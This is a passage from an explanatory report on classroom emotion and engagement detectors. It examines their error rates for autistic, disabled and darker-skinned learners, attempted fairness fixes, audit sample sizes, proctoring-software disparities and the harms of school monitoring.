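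Detector performance often varied more with how students described themselves. The boredom detector had an AUC of 0.56 for students who wrote things like "good student" or "good at math", compared with 0.74 for those who used neutral descriptions like "student". A student who takes pride in being good at school may keep working carefully when she is bored, so the log would show little sign of her boredom. The frustration detector also worked less well for students with a positive view of themselves as learners (0.74) than for those who wrote things like "don't like school" (0.94). The confusion detector worked better for students who called themselves kind or respectful (0.78) than for those who didn't mention such traits (0.58).

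These gaps are based on very few students and observations. Ten students described themselves negatively as learners. Observers recorded frustration 42 times among 163 students, so ten students would account for two or three of those moments, and the AUC of 0.94 may depend on them. Eighteen students named the West African nationality, but the group analyzed may be smaller, because the paper's counts of answers cover 183 students, while the analysis used 95. If all 18 were included and observed about as often as the others, the data would contain about 12 moments of confusion from them. The margin of error on an AUC of 0.55 would then be about ±0.18, much larger than the gap of 0.11.

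The study also made more than 100 comparisons across pairs of groups, detectors and performance measures. With groups this small, some differences of 0.1 would appear by chance even if the detectors worked equally well for everyone. On a third measure, which compares the spread of a detector's predictions between groups, no difference reached the researchers' threshold for bias. The researchers write that their results "should not be treated as definitive evidence of bias".

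The study shows that an audit by race and gender alone could miss differences that matter in a particular school, but it gives no firm estimate of how poorly the detectors work for West African students. It also can't show whether the observers identified these students' confusion any more accurately than the detector did, because the observers' labels were the standard for the test.

A larger study could test whether the gap for West African students is real. If confusion were as common as in these classrooms, researchers would need about 1,000 observations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUCs of 0.55 and 0.66. At about five observations per student, that means roughly 200 West African students and 200 others, or somewhat fewer if observers watched each student more often.

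## Can better data, labels or personal models remove the gap?

Developers have tried to reduce unequal errors with more varied training data, training methods designed to be fairer, better labels, signals from the body, and models fitted to individual learners. None of these addresses all three sources of error (failed capture, signs that differ in meaning, and wrong labels), and some can make a detector look fairer without making it more accurate.

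### More varied training data

More varied data helps most with capture failures. Software trained on photographs of people with facial palsy placed facial landmarks much more accurately, and retraining on altered images halved the gap the Vanderbilt group measured between the lightest and darkest skin types. The corner of a mouth has a definite position, so people can mark it correctly and software can learn to find it.

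Data alone can't help when the same sign has opposite meanings for different pupils. In an invented example, non-autistic pupils who look away from the teacher are off task 60% of the time, but autistic pupils who do so are off task only 20% of the time. Both groups look away equally often. The detector uses only the direction of gaze, and flags a pupil when she is more likely than not to be off task.

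If autistic pupils supply 3% of the training data, the detector learns to give any pupil who looks away a 59% chance of being off task. It therefore flags everyone who looks away, and 80% of its flags on autistic pupils are wrong. If the developers raise the autistic share to half, the chance falls to 40%, so the detector flags nobody and misses every non-autistic pupil who looks away out of boredom. No mix of pupils makes the detector right for both groups, because looking away can mean different things and gaze direction alone doesn't show which one applies.

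Adding another input, such as whether the pupil answers the next question correctly, might solve this. Training separately on autistic learners might too, but it did not help Grossard's facial expression classifier, perhaps because autistic expressions vary so much from person to person.

Developers can also set the reference norm before they collect any data. *Measuring Engagement in Robot-Assisted Therapy for Autistic Children* describes a detector that treats pleasant feelings and high arousal as signs of engagement. By that definition, a child working calmly and seriously on a puzzle counts as less engaged than one laughing at the robot. Filming more calm, serious children would not change the result unless the developers also changed the definition.

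### Training a model to ignore gender

Fairness-aware training changes how the model learns. Thiering, Zelkin and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Assessment of Students' Classroom Engagement with Bias Mitigated Multi-Task Model*, used DAiSEE, the set of online-learner videos that the Soroti team also used. Ten crowd workers had rated each of its 9,068 clips. They most often rated women's engagement "very high" and men's "high". A model trained on these ratings reproduced the difference, rating 43% of the images of women "very high" and 23% of the images of men.

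To break the link, the researchers first trained a network to recognise gender, using more than 38,000 photographs from another collection. They froze this network and added a second branch, which receives the same image features and estimates engagement. Each branch has weights, numbers that determine how much it relies on each feature. During training, the software tries to minimise this total:

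prediction error + λ × overlap between the two branches' weights

The overlap is small when the branches rely on different combinations of features, and λ sets its weight in the total. The engagement branch can reduce the total by avoiding features the gender branch uses, perhaps hair or jaw shape. This separation gives the method its name, attribute-orthogonal regularisation.

Afterwards, the model gave men and women almost the same distribution of scores. The correlation between the two distributions rose from 0.897 to 0.999. (The first figure sounds high, but it describes the 20-point gap between 43% and 23%. With only four possible scores, a correlation is a crude measure of how different two distributions are.)

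Accuracy fell from 54.5% to 48% as training continued, slightly below the 49% that a program would have scored by always answering "high". For "very high" engagement, the F1 score fell from 0.50 to 0.37 among women and hardly changed among men, so the model became more equal partly by getting worse for women.

Thiering and colleagues point out that lower accuracy may not be a bad sign. If the crowd workers favoured women, a model that stops copying that bias should agree less with their labels. But if the women really were more engaged, the method has introduced an error. The researchers could not tell which was true, and chose to treat equal distributions as the ideal.

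That choice could harm pupils with ADHD. Classroom observers found them on task about 75% of the time, against 88% for their classmates. If those figures are right, a perfect detector would flag pupils with ADHD as off task 25% of the time and their classmates 12% of the time. A detector forced to flag both groups 12% of the time would miss at least half of the moments when pupils with ADHD were off task. If the observers misread many of these pupils, equal flag rates might be more accurate, so somebody has to find out whether they did before choosing the method.

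The study covered only gender, and DAiSEE has no labels for disability. To use the same method for autism, developers would need a network that recognises autism from a pupil's face or movements, which could take away her choice about whether to disclose it. The engagement branch would also learn to avoid features common in autistic pupils, when it needs to learn how those features relate to engagement.

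### Penalising unequal errors

Another method lets the scores differ but penalises differences in error. *Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation* (Fragkiadakis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tests it on DIPSER, a set of recordings of 57 students in scheduled classes. Cameras filmed the students' faces, smartwatches recorded their heart rate and movement, and experts rated each student's attention every second on a scale from 1 to 5. The model uses ten seconds of data to estimate the rating at the end of that period.

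During training, the software calculates the model's average error for each student, then averages these errors within each group. The penalty is the highest group average minus the lowest. If the error were 0.30 for men and 0.28 for women, the penalty would be 0.02. The software multiplies the penalty by a chosen weight and adds it to the ordinary training error. The model can reduce the penalty by becoming either more accurate for men or less accurate for women.

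The researchers trained the model on 39 students, used nine others to choose the strength of the penalty, and tested the model on the remaining nine. They trained separate models for gender and age.

| Gap in average error | Students used to choose the penalty | New students |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, without penalty | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| Gender, with penalty | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| Age, without penalty | 0.105 | 0.126 |
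| Age, with penalty | 0.093 | 0.150 |

The penalty reduced the gender and age gaps among the students used to choose it but widened both among new students. To check whether this was due to an unlucky division of the 57 students, the researchers divided them in ten other ways. Among new students, the penalty reduced the gender gap in three of the ten divisions and the age gap in two.

This probably happened because there were too few people. The nine new students included three men and one person in the oldest age group, so one unusual student could change a group's result. The model may also have become more accurate for the 12 men in the training data without learning anything that applied to other men. More video of the same 12 men would not help much.

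The model was also only a little more accurate than guessing. Its average error without a penalty was 0.283, compared with 0.312 for always guessing the average rating. A version that used only the smartwatch did no better than guessing, at 0.313. It had the smallest age gap of the three models tested, but also the largest error for the worst-served age group. A vendor who advertised only a small gap could therefore be selling a detector that works badly for everybody.

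Fragkiadakis and colleagues had software estimate each student's gender and age from the video. They left out ethnicity because the software classed about 95% of the students as white. They had no data on disability. If 3% of students are autistic, a group of 57 would contain one or two, and the nine test students would probably include none.

So neither study shows that fairness-aware training helps disabled learners. Even a penalty that worked perfectly would only equalise errors measured against the experts' ratings. The experts' mistakes and their idea of what attention looks like would remain.

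### How labels limit a detector

In the invented school, 80 of the 100 autistic learners are working. Suppose observers wrongly mark 24 of the 80 as disengaged, and a detector learns to copy the observers exactly. According to the labels, only 56 autistic learners are working. The detector flags none of these 56, so its measured false alarm rate is zero, but its true rate is 24 out of 80, or 30%.

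This detector would score 100%, while one that was right about all 100 learners would score only 76%. A fairness penalty would not help, because the copying detector has no measured errors to equalise.

Averaging labels from more raters reduces the effect of occasional errors, such as a wrong button press, but not of a mistaken belief that all the raters share. If asking the learners reduced wrong labels from 24 to 8, a detector that copied the new labels would have an actual false alarm rate of 10%.

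Of these repairs, therefore, only better labels directly correct wrong ones, and developers sometimes already have the data to make them. DIPSER includes students' own assessments, but Fragkiadakis and colleagues used only the experts' ratings.

### Observers' labels and students' own reports

Zambrano and colleagues compared what observers see with what students report. In their study, 124 middle-school students played Crystal Island, a science game about investigating an outbreak of illness. Two certified observers used the BROMP method to observe the students, and a character in the game sent the students messages asking how they felt.

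The observers recorded concentration 82% of the time and boredom 5%, while the students reported being focused 29% of the time and bored 32%. The game collected the students' reports mostly when they reached certain milestones, so the two sets of figures don't describe the same moments, and the observers did not necessarily overlook all the boredom that students reported.

The researchers also trained one set of detectors on the observers' labels and another on the students' reports, and applied both to the same 15,964 clips of play, each lasting 20 seconds. The two sets agreed only weakly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their correlation was 0.24 for happiness, 0.20 for concentration, 0.16 for frustration, 0.09 for boredom and 0.01 for confusion.

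Some of this disagreement is noise, because the detectors were only moderately accurate. Most had AUCs between 0.67 and 0.80 when tested on students who were not in the training data. But when the detector trained on students' reports gave a high score for confusion, the one trained on observers' labels tended to give a high score for concentration. A confused student who is trying hard to work something out may well look focused.

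Neither kind of label was clearly better. Among 46 students, those the observer-based detector rated as more bored tended to learn less, with a correlation of −0.39. For the detector based on students' reports, the correlation was −0.23, which could be due to chance. But students whom that detector rated as more bored tended to have less confidence in their own ability, a link the observer-based detector did not reliably pick up. Zambrano and colleagues conclude that the labels capture different parts of a student's experience, and that using both sets of detectors may be better than using one.

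A school that buys a "boredom detector" should therefore ask who labelled the boredom in its training data. The difference may be larger for an autistic pupil whose face observers find hard to read, but the study did not compare neurodivergent students with others. Self-report is not an easy solution either. In earlier research that the paper cites, students found labelling videos of themselves so uncomfortable that the researchers abandoned the procedure.

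A developer could use both accounts and label a moment "unknown" when they conflict. This would leave less training data, and the detector would have to learn to give no answer in similar moments. But it would make fewer confident claims about learners whom even people do not understand.

### A model for each child

A personal model is meant to learn what a sign means in one learner. *Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement* (Rudovic, Lee and colleagues, 2018), by Rosalind Picard's colleagues at MIT, is the best-known example for autistic children. The team used cameras, microphones and a wristband to record 35 autistic children aged 3 to 13, 17 in Japan and 18 in Serbia, each during one 25-minute therapy session with a small humanoid robot. Five experts later rated how pleasant each child's feelings seemed, how calm or excited the child was, and how engaged.

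The researchers first trained a single network on all the children. They then made a copy for each country, further copies for boys and girls, and finally one for each child. They adjusted each copy with data from the children it was meant for. The network also received specialists' scores for each child's autistic traits.

On data held back from training, the personal version estimated engagement significantly better than the shared network for 31 of the 35 children. It was better for 24 children on pleasantness and 23 on arousal. It did worse for the two Japanese girls, because data from only two children was too little to adjust the copy for girls in Japan.

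An analysis of the network suggests why personal models might work. Body movement affected its estimate of engagement in opposite ways in Japan and Serbia, much as looking away had opposite meanings in the invented example. A shared network would have been a compromise between the two. But this difference may not be cultural, because the two groups also differed in their autism scores and the Serbian children moved around more.

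The personal model's agreement with the experts was 59%, compared with 55% among the experts themselves. MIT News reported the result in similar terms when *Science Robotics* published it in June 2018. The model's target was the average of five ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's, so the higher figure does not mean that it understood the children better than people did. Rudovic and colleagues also warn against that conclusion.

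The test was also easier than ordinary use. The researchers divided each child's data at random, so a test moment could come from seconds before or after a training moment in the same session. The result doesn't show whether the model would recognise the same child's engagement a week later or in another room. It also doesn't show how well the system works for a new child, who would need her own copy of the model. At least one kind of signal was missing in 48% of the data, for instance because the camera couldn't see the child's face or the child refused the wristband.

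Personal models can make label errors worse. If the experts labelling the data mistook a girl's rocking for disengagement, a shared network might learn only a weak link between the two, because most children don't rock. Her personal model would learn a stronger link, so it would agree better with the experts but misread her more consistently.

A pupil could provide the labels herself, but this takes time. Observers found confusion in 13% of moments in the MATHia classrooms. If she were confused that often and answered five questions a day about how she felt, a developer would need about nine school weeks to collect 30 examples of her confusion. By then she might be studying a different topic, sitting somewhere else or taking different medication. A simpler form of personalisation may be more practical, such as comparing the length of her pauses with what is usual for her instead of with the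 class average.

### Adding signals from the body

A wristband still works when a camera can't see the learner's face, and it doesn't rely on her smiling when she is happy. The most encouraging recent evidence for adding one comes from a study of autistic children by Kiejdo and colleagues, in which a wristband greatly improved on the program FaceReader. The study used 99 recordings totaling almost 17 hours, and most came from North Macedonia.

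The researchers tested the system on children who were not in the training data, so this was a better test than Rudovic's of how well such a system works on new learners. They built one model for each of four signals: the face, heart rate, skin temperature and the skin's electrical conductivity. Each model estimated the strength of six emotions, which gave 24 numbers. A final classifier learned how much weight to give each number and chose an emotion.

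None of the four signals was much use alone, with balanced accuracies between 16% and 26%. The combined model reached 64%, but some of that gain may have come from the final classifier, which the researchers set to give more weight to rare emotions, rather than from the signals complementing one another. The test also had few examples of some emotions. The published results for anger are consistent with as few as 13 angry moments.

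A second version kept the disagreements among the three students who had labelled the videos, instead of using the majority's label. If two saw happiness and one saw anger, the moment counted as two-thirds happy and one-third angry. This version was right 78% of the time, against 68% for the first, so a school comparing accuracy alone would choose it. But its balanced accuracy was only 48%. It labelled the child happy nearly every time and missed every moment in which anger was the main emotion.

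The wristband data also can't reveal feelings that the labels leave out. The three students judged the children mainly by their faces and movements. If an autistic child was distressed but smiling, the students would probably have labelled her happy, and the model would have learned to associate her racing heart with happiness. Body signals are more promising when the labels record something that staff can see and time, as in the hospital study of self-injury.

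There is less reason to expect them to detect attention. The smartwatch in the DIPSER study identified it no better than guessing, although the watch did not measure skin conductivity.

### How many learners an audit needs

Whichever fix a developer chooses, someone has to check whether it worked for disabled learners, and this is difficult with small groups. Suppose a detector has a false alarm rate of 10% for other learners at a school. The school tests it on 20 autistic learners who are working, and it wrongly flags six. The measured false alarm rate for this group is 30%, but the margin of error is about 20 percentage points, so the true rate could be 50%, or it could be 10%, the same as for the other learners.

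Even if the detector flagged none of the 20, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 14%.

With 200 autistic learners, the margin of error shrinks to about six percentage points. But if 3% of pupils are autistic, an auditor would need a pool of about 6,700 pupils to find 200. A school with 1,000 pupils would have about 30, so it couldn't do a precise audit alone.

Testing 62 pupils per group would probably reveal a difference between 10% and 30%, but would not be enough for a smaller one. To detect a difference between 10% and 15%, the auditor would need nearly 700 pupils in each group, and would have to search among about 23,000 to find that many who are autistic. The search would have to be larger still to find as many autistic girls, or autistic pupils who also have alexithymia. If a group makes up one pupil in a thousand, such as users of a particular communication device,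 the auditor would have to search among 200,000 pupils to find 200.

A vendor can reduce the search by recruiting through clinics, disability organisations and specialist schools. This is much cheaper than testing whole districts, and buyers can reasonably demand it. However, most volunteers would have a diagnosis and some support, and the detector might work differently for others.

### Who would tell the software about a diagnosis?

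An audit by diagnosis works only if learners have a diagnosis and are willing to share it. *Perceived Risks and Benefits of Disclosing ADHD to AI-based Educational Technologies* (Pierrès, Darvishy and Christen, 2025) reports interviews with 20 students with ADHD at universities in German-speaking Switzerland. The researchers described two imaginary systems to them: a warning system that alerted staff when a student seemed likely to fail or drop out, and an AI tutor. Neither detected emotions, but the warning system would have based its predictions partly on students' clicks and time online, as log-based detectors do.

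Thirteen of the 20 students would tell the warning system about their ADHD, mostly because they hoped for more accurate predictions or more suitable help. The seven who would not mainly feared bias or saw no benefit. Fourteen would tell the tutor. Students who had not told their university were more reluctant to tell either one, especially the warning system.

Twelve students thought the predictions could be wrong, and six connected this with ADHD. One always did her work at the last minute and expected many warnings for not having started, which she said "would stress me out even more". Telling the system about her ADHD might prevent these warnings, but only if its developers knew how students with ADHD work and had adjusted its predictions to account for that.

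Many of the students did not want lecturers to see the information, because it might affect their grades. The students were more comfortable with staff using anonymous data to improve a course, and two would disclose their ADHD to the warning system because doing so might help others. An audit could meet these conditions if an outside body collected the diagnoses, kept them from teachers and published only group results. Small groups would also be a problem here, because a result for "the three pupils who use switches" is hardly anonymous.

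The sample was small, and people who volunteer to talk about ADHD may be unusually open about it. They were also adults imagining a system, and a pupil may answer differently about a camera in her own classroom. As a rough illustration, if autistic pupils disclosed their autism at the same rate as these students disclosed their ADHD to the imagined warning system, an auditor who needed 200 autistic pupils would need to approach a population of about 10,300 instead of 6,700. A more serious problem is that pupils who refuse to disclose may differ from those who agree. Pupils who mask their autism, for example, may be both the least willing to disclose it and the most likely to have their distress missed.

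Many learners also have no diagnosis to disclose. Thirteen of the 20 students found out that they had ADHD only after they turned 18, so an audit of their secondary schools would have counted them among the pupils without it. Miscounting them would barely distort the comparison. If undiagnosed pupils made up 5% of the comparison group and had a false alarm rate of 30% instead of 10%, the group's rate would rise only to 11%. But the audit would not show how the detector performed for these pupils, and they could not cite a diagnosis to explain a wrong flag.

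A school can test the system on one pupil at a time without collecting her diagnosis or asking why she works differently. The pupil and an adult she trusts could review a sample of moments and decide whether she had been working in each. If they identified 80 moments of work spread over several weeks, and the system had wrongly flagged 30% of them, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. This would give the school a reasonable estimate of how often the system wrongly flags her, although it would depend on her memory and on how well she knows her own states. It would not show how the system performs for autistic pupils in general.

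## What happens to a learner who is wrongly flagged or wrongly passed over?

A pupil who is wrongly flagged may lose a few seconds or a place in an exam, depending on how her school responds. If the system misses a pupil who is struggling, she may be unaffected because her teacher notices the problem anyway, or she may go without help for months.

### From a prompt to a report home

Some systems act on an estimate before anyone has looked at it. Jie and Li (2026), in *Design of interactive feedback system for university online education classroom*, describe one that estimates a student's emotion in an average of 149 milliseconds, then notifies the instructor and sends the student recommendations. They report an accuracy of 93.3%. At one estimate a minute, that would mean about three wrong estimates per student in a 50-minute class, and probably more for students unlike those in the training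 data.

Giving a learner an easier task she doesn't need can waste a whole lesson, far more time than an unnecessary prompt, and may cause the disengagement the software wrongly detected. For example, a mathematics program might wrongly flag a pupil as frustrated and give her simpler equations. Bored with practising what she already knows, she might start clicking carelessly, which would make the next flag correct. Her log would then show a loss of interest even in easy work. This example is hypothetical, but AutoTutor's emotional support did set back learners who already knew a lot, at least in the first half-hour.

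When the system wrongly flags a pupil on the teacher's screen, the teacher has a chance to catch the error. Asking the pupil what they are working on does little harm. But if the teacher tells off a pupil who was concentrating with their head down, the pupil may decide it is safer to look attentive than to concentrate on the work.

Teachers can also attach penalties that the system's buyers never planned. Wang Xuanhui (王选辉), in *南京大学回应“智慧教室”争议* (2026), reports that the Nanjing University teacher who linked attendance data to grades also warned that students' exam results could be cancelled based on the data. The university denied the link to grades. The warning concerned attendance, which is much easier to measure than attention.

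Reports to parents turn many small errors into one official-looking number. Suppose two pupils each work for 90% of the week, and the detector misses 20% of the moments when they aren't working. It also wrongly flags 10% of the first pupil's working time, so her parents read that she was focused 83% of the time. For the second pupil it wrongly flags 30%, and her parents read 65%. More data would make both figures steadier but wouldn't close the 18-point gap. The parents weren't in the room, so they can't tell that both girls worked for the same share of the week.

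### Ten checks instead of one

A school may try to protect pupils from stray errors by waiting for several alarms before it acts. Suppose the software checks each pupil ten times in a lesson and flags her only after three alarms, and that its errors are independent, so an error on one check doesn't change the chance of an error on the next.

Over ten checks, an engaged pupil with a false alarm rate of 10% has a 35% chance of no false alarms, a 39% chance of one and a 19% chance of two, which leaves a 7% chance of three or more. For an engaged pupil with a rate of 30%, the same three chances are 3%, 12% and 23%, which leaves 62%. The second pupil is three times as likely as the first to be wrongly flagged on a single check, and almost nine times as likely to be wrongly flagged three or more times in ten checks.

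| Rule | Chance of a wrong flag at a 10% false alarm rate | Chance of a wrong flag at a 30% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm in one check | 10% | 30% |
| Three alarms in ten checks | 7% | 62% |
| Three in ten, at least once in five lessons | 31% | 99% |
| Six alarms in 20 checks | 1% | 58% |

In the invented school, 720 non-autistic and 80 autistic learners are working. The three-in-ten rule would wrongly flag about 51 of the non-autistic learners and 49 of the autistic learners, although the autistic group is a ninth of the size. Requiring six alarms in twenty checks instead would protect almost all the non-autistic learners but hardly help the autistic ones. This is because, with more checks, each pupil's share of alarms settles near her own false alarm rate, and the autistic learners' rate is already at the three-in-ten threshold.

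Real errors are seldom independent. A pupil who rocks in one minute will often be rocking in the next, and a pupil with facial palsy has it at every check. In the extreme case, 30% of the autistic learners who are working trigger an alarm every time and the others never do. The group's false alarm rate is still 30% per check, but the three-in-ten rule now flags 30% of them instead of 62%. After five lessons the figure is still 30%, because the software flags the same learners each time. If errors in the other group also come from fixed traits, the gap between the groups stays threefold however many checks the school makes.

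That is better for the group as a whole but worse for the 24 learners who get ten alarms out of ten in every lesson. A teacher would take ten alarms as much stronger evidence than one, even though all ten repeat the same mistake.

Most groups probably fall somewhere in between. If half the autistic learners had a false alarm rate of 50% and the other half 10%, the rule would wrongly flag 95% of the first half and 7% of the second. Checking more often can't correct an error that comes from a lasting trait, so the school needs a different kind of check, such as looking at the pupil's work. If a pupil is flagged every week but her work stays good, the flags are probably this kind of error.

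### When the software raises no alarm

Repeated checks help when misses happen by chance. If a detector misses a distressed pupil on 20% of checks, and the misses are independent, the chance that it raises fewer than three alarms in ten checks is less than 1 in 10,000. But if her face stays neutral however upset she is, a face-reading detector may miss her distress on every check all year.

Whether being passed over harms a pupil depends partly on what her teacher would have noticed without the software. Flags also redirect the teacher's time. Suppose a teacher has 20 minutes to go round 30 pupils, or 40 seconds each. If the software flags six pupils and the teacher gives each of them two minutes, the other 24 get 20 seconds each. A struggling pupil whom the software missed gets half the time she would have had without it. The same shift of attention helped low scorers in the Lumilo trial,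 but that depended on the alerts picking out pupils who needed help.

When a system repeatedly misses a pupil's difficulties, its record can also count against her later. If her parents ask for an assessment because she comes home exhausted every day, the school may reply that the system found her engaged 95% of the time. A wrongly flagged pupil knows what to dispute if somebody tells her about the flag, but a missed pupil sees nothing to complain about. Complaints and news reports will therefore cover false alarms much more than misses.

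### Exam software as a test case

The best-documented flags based on behaviour come from software that monitors students taking exams at home. It infers cheating, not emotion, but uses some of the same signals, such as whether the camera can see a face and whether the student leaves the frame.

*Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (Yoder-Himes et al., 2022) examined Respondus Monitor, which at least 1,500 American universities used. The program flags events such as a face disappearing or a second person appearing. It combines the flags into a low, medium or high priority score and puts the high scores at the top of the instructor's list. The researchers looked at one exam in each of four science and technology courses at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020, and sorted 357 students by skin tone.

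| Skin tone | Students | Flags per exam | "Missing from frame" flags per exam | Share of exam in which the software detected a face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | 41 | 6.07 | 4.79 | 78% |
| Medium | 187 | 1.91 | 1.39 | 87% |
| Lighter | 129 | 1.19 | 0.83 | 92% |

About four fifths of the difference between the darker and lighter groups came from "missing from frame" flags, so the main problem was probably that the software failed to detect students, which better training data can reduce. Darker-skinned women fared worst, with 5.6 times as many flags as lighter-skinned women, though the group included only 24 darker-skinned women.

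The researchers then watched the recordings of 298 students to see whether behaviour explained the gap. They found no significant differences between groups in apparent cheating, noise or movement. Students with darker and medium skin more often had the light behind or beside them. This could account for some of the flags, but the researchers thought the difference was too small to explain the whole gap.

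The reviewers saw possible cheating in 12 recordings, none of them of Black students. The software had given eight of the 12 a low priority and two a high one. Since 82% of all the students had a low priority, about ten of any 12 chosen at random would have been rated low. The score therefore did little to separate suspicious recordings from the rest, though 12 cases are too few for a firm estimate and the reviewers may have misjudged some of them.

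In a Dutch experiment reported in *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, Bergmans and colleagues (2021) asked six of 30 volunteers to cheat in an exam, so they did not have to judge who had cheated. Proctorio flagged none of the six.

The Louisville study measured flags but not what instructors did about them, so it doesn't show how many students were accused. A flag can still do harm before any instructor sees it. If the instructor turns on live alerts, the student gets a message during the exam saying that her face is missing and asking her to respond. In other cases the student can't start the exam. The law student Areeb Khan got a message attributing the problem to poor lighting when he tried to sign in to a practice bar exam, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition*. He moved to the brightest room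 in his flat, the bathroom, but the problem continued. An article in a University of Wisconsin–Madison press digest mentions students there and elsewhere who had to pause tests, or couldn't take them, because software failed to recognise darker faces.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that ExamSoft's software flagged about a third of the nearly 9,000 people who took California's bar exam online in October 2020. After reviewing the recordings, the State Bar pursued only a small minority of these cases. Human review therefore prevented most of the possible harm, but it took a great deal of work, and people who had done nothing wrong still had some anxious weeks.

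Disabled students have complained about such software from the start. Lydia X. Z. Brown's *How Automated Test Proctoring Software Discriminates Against Disabled Students* (2020) lists behaviour that the software may treat as suspicious, such as a student with Tourette's syndrome having tics, one with dyslexia reading questions aloud, or one with Crohn's disease going to the toilet several times. Other disabled people objected to being excluded from remote exams. In 2020 a group of disabled bar applicants sued the State Bar of California because it expected them to sit the exam in person during the pandemic if the adjustments they needed didn't fit the remote version.

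These complaints show how the software can fail disabled students, but not how often it does. Yoder-Himes and colleagues compared students by skin tone, race and sex, not by disability. Their method would also work for disability if enough students were willing to disclose it.

### Measured harm and reported fear in monitored schools

American schools also use software that scans pupils' searches, messages and documents for signs of self-harm or violence. It analyzes text instead of faces, so its error rates can't be used to estimate those of emotion detectors. But its use shows how schools respond when software flags a child.

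Valeska's *Automated Student Monitoring and Equal Access to Public Education* collects cases from journalists' investigations, several of them by the Associated Press in 2025. In Fairview, Tennessee, the software flagged a 13-year-old's offensive joke in a school chat. Administrators called the police, who strip-searched her and held her overnight. In Lawrence, Kansas, the district's system raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. Staff judged nearly two thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 triggered by homework. In Vancouver, Washington, the district answered a public records request by releasing nearly 3,500 sensitive pupil documents, many of them presumably harmless, without removing names or other private details.

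Neither the Lawrence figure, which is a measurement, nor the arrest, which is a documented harm to one child, gives a rate for disabled pupils. Most of the evidence on these pupils comes from surveys by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties organisation, and some of the answers are more direct evidence of harm than others.

The closest evidence is about school discipline. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Tech for School Discipline?* (2022), 81% of teachers said their school monitored pupils' activity, and nearly half of those said this was partly to find rule-breaking. Education Week (2023) reports that both teachers and students saw some groups get into trouble more often as a result. The Federation of American Scientists cites a finding that special education teachers are more likely to know students who got into trouble, or were contacted by the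 police, because of monitoring. This suggests unequal discipline, but special education teachers may just hear about more of these cases, because handling them is often part of their job. School discipline records, broken down by disability and by what prompted each case, would be better evidence.

Students also report changing what they write. In a 2022 survey that Valeska cites, 67% of students with physical disabilities said they had held back their true thoughts because of monitoring, compared with 46% of other students. Among students with learning differences, 60% said so, compared with 45% of other students. The two disabled groups had only 48 and 92 students, so their margins of error are about 13 and 10 percentage points. The gaps are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

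Monitoring software can miss students who hold back because they know it scans their writing. Valeska imagines a student with depression who needs to write to her counsellor about suicidal thoughts. The student's only account is scanned for exactly those words, so she writes nothing. The district's records would show no alert or other sign of a problem.

Worry about privacy is the least direct evidence of harm, and the results are mixed. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Students With Disabilities, Mental Health, And Student Activity Monitoring* (2022) found concern among 65% of students with physical disabilities and 56% of others, a difference that could be due to chance. The Center's *Hand in Hand*, based on a survey from June to August 2025, found a clearer gap. Of 394 students with a formal plan for special education or disability support, 60% were concerned, compared with 42%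 of 632 students without one. The same survey found that trouble at school and contact with the police because of monitoring were still common, but no more common than the year before.

There is less reporting on cameras. Brookings' *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* lists eye and body tracking among the methods that American school districts increasingly use. It also mentions wrongful profiling, discipline and arrests, but these followed from what students did online. They are a warning about how schools might treat a camera's flag, but they aren't cases of a camera misreading a child.

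### Do teachers defer to the screen?

The usual answer to worries about false alarms is that a teacher makes the decision. EdTech Magazine's *AI as an Extra Set of Eyes* (2026), for example, recommends pairing AI tools with teachers' "knowledge and judgment". This works only if teachers are willing to overrule the tools.

An experiment outside education gives some reason to doubt that teachers will catch the software's mistakes. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students carry out a simulated flight task with a computer aid that was usually right. Some followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. They also overlooked events the aid did not report, and did worse on these than people who had no aid. A teacher who reacted the same way would accept false alarms and overlook pupils the software missed.

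Teachers may respond to alerts differently from pilots, however, because they know their pupils. Some teachers in the Lumilo study treated an alert as a reason to find out more. But the trial didn't record how often teachers accepted a wrong alert, so it can't settle whether they differ from pilots in this respect.

Lumilo's alerts were also unusually easy to check. A teacher can look at a screen and see that a pupil has done nothing for two minutes, but she has no similar way to check a label such as "bored". Teachers seem more likely to defer to a system when its output is hard to check.

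A teacher may also overrule the software more often for some pupils than for others. Suppose a detector wrongly flags every pupil at 10% of checks. The teacher dismisses half of the wrong flags on pupils she thinks of as hard-working, but only one in ten of those on pupils she thinks of as difficult. She then acts on a wrong flag at 5% of checks for the first group and 9% for the second, although the detector's error rate is the same for both.

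Researchers could test whether teachers defer to alerts in ordinary lessons by adding a few random ones that only prompt the teacher to check on a pupil. An observer would record whether she looked at the pupil's work before deciding what was wrong, and whether she visited pupils without alerts less often than before. The alerts would have to be harmless, because some pupils would be flagged for no reason.

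### Does monitoring make learners mask?

Any pupil can feign attention for a camera. In an article translated by China Digital Times, Ye Kefei predicts that counting raised heads would make students preoccupied with posture and discourage ordinary academic behaviour, such as looking confused or stopping to think. ARTICLE 19's account of pupils feigning interest under Hanwang's system is closer to evidence, although it doesn't show how many did so.

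The best classroom test is again the Lumilo trial, in which pupils worked harder when they saw the teacher wearing the glasses, even when the glasses showed no analytics. The trial included no separate analysis of autistic pupils, and no one was asked whether they were masking, which involves hiding distress or suppressing movements.

Masking can harm pupils in ways that their test scores may not show. Cage and Troxell-Whitman (2019) surveyed 262 autistic adults and found worse mental health among those who masked a lot, or who masked in some settings and not in others, than among those who masked little. The survey can't establish whether masking caused the difference, because people under strain may also have more reason to mask. In a classroom test, researchers could turn a monitoring system on some weeks and off others, tell pupils whether it was on, and ask them at the end of each week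 how much they had masked. They would also need to measure what the pupils learned and how tired they were.

If monitoring does increase masking, the detector will seem to improve. In the invented school, it wrongly flags 24 of the 80 autistic learners who are working. If 16 of them learn to keep still and face the front, the false alarm rate falls to 10%, the same as for everyone else, and an audit would show no gap. But those 16 would spend part of every lesson on keeping still, and the detector would be less likely to detect when one of them was in trouble.

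## Does the European ban draw the line in the right place?

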